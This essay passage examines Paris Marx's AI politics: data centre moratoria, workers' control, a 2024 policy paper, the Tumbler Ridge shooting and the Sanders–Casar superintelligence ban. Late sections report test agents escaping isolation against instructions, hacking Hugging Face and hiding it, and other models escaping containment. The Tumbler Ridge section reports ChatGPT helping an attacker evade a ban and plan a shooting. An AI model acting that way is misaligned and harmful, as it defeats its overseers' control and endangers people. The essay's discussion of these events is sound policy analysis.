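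Usage figures from 2026 count against Marx because they show that people want these products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But most users pay nothing, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would give up to keep the products. Uber's early popularity similarly depended on fares that investors subsidised.

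Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, provide evidence that AI is useful as well as popular. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Some of that gain is held up because AI helps researchers produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

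Hurricane forecasting is the clearest case of AI meeting a social need. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, which gives towns an extra day to decide whether to evacuate. But this specialised system needs far less computation than a general-purpose chatbot with a billion users, so while it is a good reason to use AI, it does little to justify building hundreds more hyperscale data centres.

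Marx partly accepts the distinction. In *What's the problem with AI?*, he allows that climate modelling may be a beneficial use, but says talk of "AI for good" distracts from what governments and companies actually do with the technology. His broad claim that generative AI has little to offer no longer holds. The narrower claim, that the benefits don't grow in proportion to the computation, is much easier to defend. It would support using computation for the weather model and the scientists' tools over AI features nobody asked for.

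### How much is enough

In his newsletter Disconnect, Marx writes that a better world needs "not nearly as much" computation as the major companies say. He raises the question of how much it would need in the abstract of his talk *The Backlash to the AI-Fueled Data Center Boom*, but gives no figure in either place. In a February 2024 episode of his podcast, which The Nation lists as *How Interfaces Shape Our Relationship to Tech*, he discussed "democratic decomputerization" with the writer Zachary Kaiser. Putting that idea into practice would still require someone to decide which computers to switch off.

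Hickel proposes that citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people chosen at random, decide which kinds of production to expand and which to shrink. He says that in experiments where people control production and resource use, 70 to 80 per cent put well-being and ecological stability first. Marx told Hickel he felt "really positive and hopeful" about such assemblies. This response to Hickel's idea is Marx's most definite answer to the question of who should judge social need.

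An assembly on data centres would have a harder job than the experiments suggest. In a Gallup poll that Wachtel cites, 71 per cent of Americans opposed new AI data centres in their area. Many of them presumably use AI. Even if they agreed that well-being matters most, they would still have to decide whether to give up free chatbots for lower electricity bills, and whether a data centre should go in someone else's town.

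Some socialists reject this approach. The geographer Matt Huber argues in *Climate Change as Class War* (2022) that a "politics of less" cannot win over workers who already have too little. He thinks the problem is who controls production, and that cutting total production is a distraction. He wants the public to own the power industry and build far more clean electricity, with the industry's unions leading the effort.

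Hickel replies that degrowth would speed up useful production by freeing engineers, materials and factories for things like trains and insulation. He and Huber both want far more public investment, so they disagree more about the overall limit than about trains. Huber's position need not favour technology companies on data centres either, because a server farm can take clean power that a steelworks or a heat pump could have used. His point about workers is more awkward for Marx, because American building unions have supported data centre projects for the construction jobs, much as organised labour once supported the car. A programme of limits needs to offer those workers something else to build.

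### Where moratoria stand

In his July 2026 article, Marx calls a moratorium on data centre construction "essential". He also praises communities that block individual projects, but proposes neither a formal local veto nor a cap measured in megawatts. In a 2024 title, he wrote that the boom "must be stopped", which is stronger than a temporary pause. He doesn't say when building should start again.

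Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. According to Sanders's office, the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its economic gains, and that it does not raise electricity prices or destroy the environment. Marx has few objections to this proposal, although he has criticised another of Sanders's AI bills. Daly judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

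States and cities have gone further. By mid-August, New York had passed a moratorium on data centers and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails, Amherst Indy reports in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Marx also cites Hamilton, Ontario, and says opponents blocked 75 major American projects in the first three months of 2026.

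Many of these pauses are short and have practical aims. Fortune (2026) describes a one-year moratorium in Merrillville, Indiana, whose council president wanted to see how a nearby project turned out before setting rules. The campaign group Food & Water Watch (2026) wants a halt because the industry is growing without a clear regulatory framework. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control over AI, which is closer to Marx's programme.

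Local resistance can stop a data centre, as it did in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people. In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of farmland outside the town. The council approved the plan, but a local party that opposed it won the most seats in the 2022 election, and Meta withdrew. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) counts this among the movement's clearest victories. The residents kept their farmland and can still use Facebook, which runs on servers elsewhere. A local veto can therefore protect one town, but it may only move the computation to another with less power to refuse.

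Critics on the left think moratoria are too weak. ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* says the Sanders bill accepts the corporate framework of the AI economy, and *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* finds that moratoria and taxes do too little about the patterns of development that left some communities vulnerable in the first place. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that the focus on buildings obscures the AI companies' concentrated power. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

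A moratorium on new data centres also wouldn't limit computation. If chips kept improving by 40 per cent a year in computation per unit of electricity, an operator could increase its computation at the same rate in the same building by replacing its old chips. The moratorium would make existing data centres more valuable, and many of them belong to the companies whose power Marx wants to reduce. A cap on electricity use would protect the grid, but computation could still grow as chips improved. To limit computation, a government would have to ration it by use, deciding, for instance, how much should go to storm forecasts and how much to generating video.

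## Workers' control and the rules Marx wants for AI

Socialists have traditionally wanted workers' control, which here means giving workers a binding say over which technologies enter their workplace and how employers use them. This would cover cases where an employer installs an AI system and tells the staff to work with it, which rationing computation would not settle.

### A binding say

Suppose a warehouse manager wants headsets that time how long each worker takes to find an item. If she consults the staff, she hears their objections but may buy the headsets anyway. If she offers retraining, she has already decided to use the headsets, and workers who lose their jobs get a training course. Worker ownership would let the staff choose the manager and share the profits, but a majority could still vote for the headsets. Workers' control would not require the staff to own any of the business,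 but the manager could not introduce the headsets until the staff had agreed to the terms, usually through a union. Those terms might include a ban on using the timings to discipline anyone.

German law contains a limited version of this. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing equipment designed to monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

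The Luddites, whose name Marx has adopted, had no such say. Parliament had outlawed trade unions, and breaking machines was one of the few ways left to pressure employers. Marx regrets the decline of unions in his own time. He has long worried more about workplaces than about runaway machines, and in an early issue of Disconnect he wrote that AI rollouts affecting workers and citizens were "the real AI scenario" to fear.

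In July 2026 Marx added that bosses often use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already want to make to cut costs. If he is right, rules about technology will not save those jobs, because employers would cut them whether or not the software worked. Workers would need a say over the layoffs as well as the technology.

The 2024 policy paper that Marx co-wrote doesn't go that far. Rikap and colleagues would have governments regularly assess how new technology affects labour and "collaborate with workers on potential solutions", which is consultation. They would also offer people training and jobs on the public digital stack. Their strongest proposal is mandatory international collective bargaining in the provision of digital and AI services, under the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Bargaining can produce a binding agreement, but its terms depend on how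 much bargaining power the workers have.

Workers also disagree with one another. Ginny Hogan's Jacobin article *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly taking opposite sides. An electrician may want to build the data centre that runs the software an office worker fears. Hogan thinks an alliance is possible because the construction unions are well placed to demand job protection and a share of profits from AI companies. But even if both workers controlled their own workplaces, somebody else would have to decide whether to build the data centre.

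### What the paper would forbid

Rikap and colleagues would ban technologies that replace labour "without offering meaningful alternatives" or that extend the surveillance or control of workers. They would also prohibit the use of AI to decide who qualifies for social support, process immigration cases or manage a workforce, and its use in surveillance and weapons.

Most of the uses on that list involve an institution with power over people who cannot easily go elsewhere. A benefit claimant can't choose another welfare office, and an automated system can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged people's annual income across the year and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients that they owed money. But Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so a ban that applied only to AI would not have covered it. A right to have a person make the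 decision would be a better safeguard.

The paper is inconsistent about AI in workplaces. One passage would prohibit it in workforce management altogether, while another would prohibit only algorithmic management tools that violate workers' fundamental rights. Under the stricter rule, a hospital could not use AI to draw up its rota, even if the nurses had asked for the system because the old rota was unfair. A complete ban would protect workers who have no power to refuse such systems, but it would also prevent workers who have that power from choosing to use them.

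For other uses, Rikap and colleagues propose a general test. Institutions should adopt AI and other digital technologies only when someone has proven their benefits and "alternative solutions have been deemed impractical". This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which would have kept many public bodies out of bad contracts. But requiring that alternatives be impractical is too strict. Google DeepMind's hurricane model would fail the test because the older forecasting models were practical, even though they were worse. The test would work better if it asked whether a new tool's advantages outweighed its drawbacks, and if it allowed small trials to provide the proof.

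Tools that remove harmful work along with the jobs are harder to judge. Content moderators look at images of murder and child abuse so that users don't have to, often for contractors in poorer countries, and some suffer lasting psychological harm. If an AI system could do nine-tenths of this work for one social media company, the ban would depend on whether the moderators had a "meaningful alternative", a term that is left undefined. A job on the public digital stack might count, but a moderator in Nairobi would need a government that could afford to create one. The adoption test might even keep people in work that harms them, since shorter shifts and better counselling are practical alternatives to the AI system.

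Workers' control works better in this case than either rule. The moderators know how bad the work is and what losing the wage would mean, and they could negotiate terms for the change. Dockers on the American West Coast did this in 1960, when their union accepted new cargo-handling machinery in return for job guarantees and early retirement pay. Mandatory bargaining would help the moderators if the social media company itself had to negotiate, not only the contractor. But the dockers' agreement did little for people who would have taken those jobs later. Moderators who voted to keep the work would likewise be choosing it for later workers.

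### AI models held in common

Rikap and colleagues also want foundation models to be a commons under public institutions. These are the large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt into chatbots and other products. Marx put his name to the proposal, yet he doubts that generative AI is worth the resources it uses. In his July article he writes that there is "no understanding or thought happening" behind a chatbot's prompt box, and that engineers cannot eliminate its false statements. These doubts raise the question of why the public should want to own such models.

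A commons could at least reduce waste. If ten companies are training ten similar models, a public institution could train one and let everyone adapt it. But every answer a model gives takes computation, and a free public chatbot might attract as many users as a private one. To reduce that computation, the institution would have to limit use or charge for it, and either would be hard to reconcile with a service meant for everyone.

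The programme's rule on training data would create another difficulty. Companies would need permission to train AI on internet content and would have to request it through a simple form. A public model that followed the same rule would have much less training data and might well be worse than today's private models.

The two positions are compatible if the proposal means only that the public should govern any foundation models a society has. Marx could support that and still hope there are very few. The paper may also be a compromise among its many contributors.

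### Extinction talk and Tumbler Ridge

Marx wants AI rules to deal with harms that people already suffer. In July he listed addiction to chatbots, isolation, encouragement of self-harm and suicide, and sexual deepfakes made without consent. His list does not include existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Marx (2026) argued in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* that talk of human extinction helps AI companies by making their products look far more capable than they are and by drawing regulators away from present harms towards scenarios that he says "will never come into being". He was writing in September 2026, during weeks of news coverage about possible extinction. Marx (2024) had already questioned the authority of Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous AI researcher to warn about the technology. In *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided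 views on AI*, he wrote that Hinton's contributions to AI don't mean he knows where it is going.

His main example in the September article is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The attacker killed their mother and brother, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school. OpenAI staff had earlier raised concerns about the violent scenarios the attacker was exploring with ChatGPT. The company banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the authorities. The attacker opened a second account, and ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding another ban. Citing *Mother Jones*, Marx writes that the chatbot then helped plan the shooting over eight months. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI.

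Marx says OpenAI could have stopped the attack. That is uncertain, because the police might not have acted on a report, but a report would have given them the chance. The 2024 paper proposes a principle of "algorithmic responsibility" that would make companies liable for the consequences of specific features of their services. This principle would strengthen the families' case.

Preventing another attack is harder to reconcile with the rest of the programme. A company can find plans for an attack only by scanning private conversations, and Marx objects to how much technology companies already watch people. Rikap and colleagues would also consider outlawing systems that claim to predict crime. A duty to report explicit plans, once a human reviewer had read them, would be narrower than either that surveillance or crime prediction, but legislators would still have to decide how much scanning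 to allow.

The case is also relevant to workers' control, because OpenAI's employees saw the danger but their leaders decided whether to report it. Staff might have gone to the police if they had had a binding say over when to report a threat, or legal protection for reporting it themselves.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the companies' warnings should be taken literally. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The ban would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

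Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had established rules and a review process. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

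Marx discussed the bill in an October interview that Democracy Now! advertised as including his critique of it. He said technology companies want people to believe that AI could decide to wipe out humanity within ten years, and called the idea "a mix of science fiction and delusion". Truthout republished the interview as *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (2026). Marx had made a similar complaint in July, before the bill existed, when he wrote that Sanders was responding to the industry's exaggerations while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was listening to experts and victims. She had warned about chatbot-related psychosis and worked to help victims of deepfakes hold the perpetrators to account.

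Marx has a point about what the bill leaves out, since the official summary contains nothing about deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicide, or AI in benefit decisions. But a company trying to distract regulators would be unlikely to choose a pause on its own most advanced work, enforced by prison sentences. Worrying about superintelligence also hasn't stopped Sanders from dealing with present harms, since he and Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced the data centre moratorium that Marx supports.

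The definition is a more serious problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The word "match" makes this plausible, because the leading models of late 2026 already match skilled people at a good deal of mathematics and programming. Cappelletti describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, which would be a higher threshold.

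Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI hype, takes a position between Marx and Sanders. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. His view shows that someone can doubt the industry's claims and still want future systems regulated.

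### The socialist argument over AI risk

Many on the left share Marx's view and use the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors that their work is important enough to deserve unprecedented sums. Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that exaggeration has caused direct harm by encouraging armies and health services to use AI that isn't ready.

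Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, replies from within the same socialist tradition. He accepts that Silicon Valley has oversold product after product and that earlier predictions of doom failed, but points out that the wolf is real in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He also cites people with no AI product to sell, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Two months after publishing Marx's July article, The Nation ran an argument similar to Phillips's, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urged readers to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

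Phillips's best evidence is a series of incidents in 2026. OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and off the web. The agents reached the open internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had escaped containment during tests.

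These events count against Marx's claim that runaway AI belongs in fiction. He describes the fear as one of chatbots that "gain sentience", but the agents did not need to be sentient to break into another company's systems. The events also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because Hugging Face was a real victim. They are still far from extinction, though. Phillips quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asks by what mechanism AI would kill everyone, and the hacking of a software platform does not show one.

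Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems. A sceptic might say that the companies disclosed these escapes to advertise how powerful their models are, but the disclosures also risked prompting investigations.

The sales-pitch theory explains the behaviour of some employees even less well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that "This is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that he judged current models to be low-risk. Cappelletti reports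 that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. If the bill passed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to stop some of their most valuable work.

The estimates may still be inaccurate. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are probably also more likely to take jobs building it. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, with no record of similar forecasts to check it against. But the agents' escapes are reason enough for rules on testing and containment,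 whatever the forecasts.

### If Marx is wrong about the risk

Most of Marx's programme would still make sense if AI did pose an existential risk. He wants public ownership because private companies build for profit, and limits on computation because data centres use resources that other people need. If the risk is real, those limits might also slow the training of the most dangerous models, and a state with a golden share might be able to block a release.

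Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that managing AI's threats will mean challenging the industry's concentrated power. The caption to Phillips's article in Jacobin calls for a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. Marx could accept that remedy without changing his mind about extinction.

Taking the risk seriously would change some of the details. If a public institution let anyone download and adapt its foundation model, it could not recall the model after someone discovered that it could break into banks. The institution would therefore need the power to keep some models closed. Workers' control would not be enough either, because the staff of an AI laboratory might vote to continue a dangerous experiment whose risks fell on everyone else. An outside inspector would need the authority to stop it.

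The 2024 paper has no rule for such an experiment. Rikap and colleagues ask states to address cybersecurity threats and interference by foreign and criminal actors, but an agent that escapes from a test is not a foreign or criminal actor. If a public laboratory's agents broke into a hospital's records, people would know which institution to hold responsible, but the paper's rules would not have required the laboratory to contain the agents.
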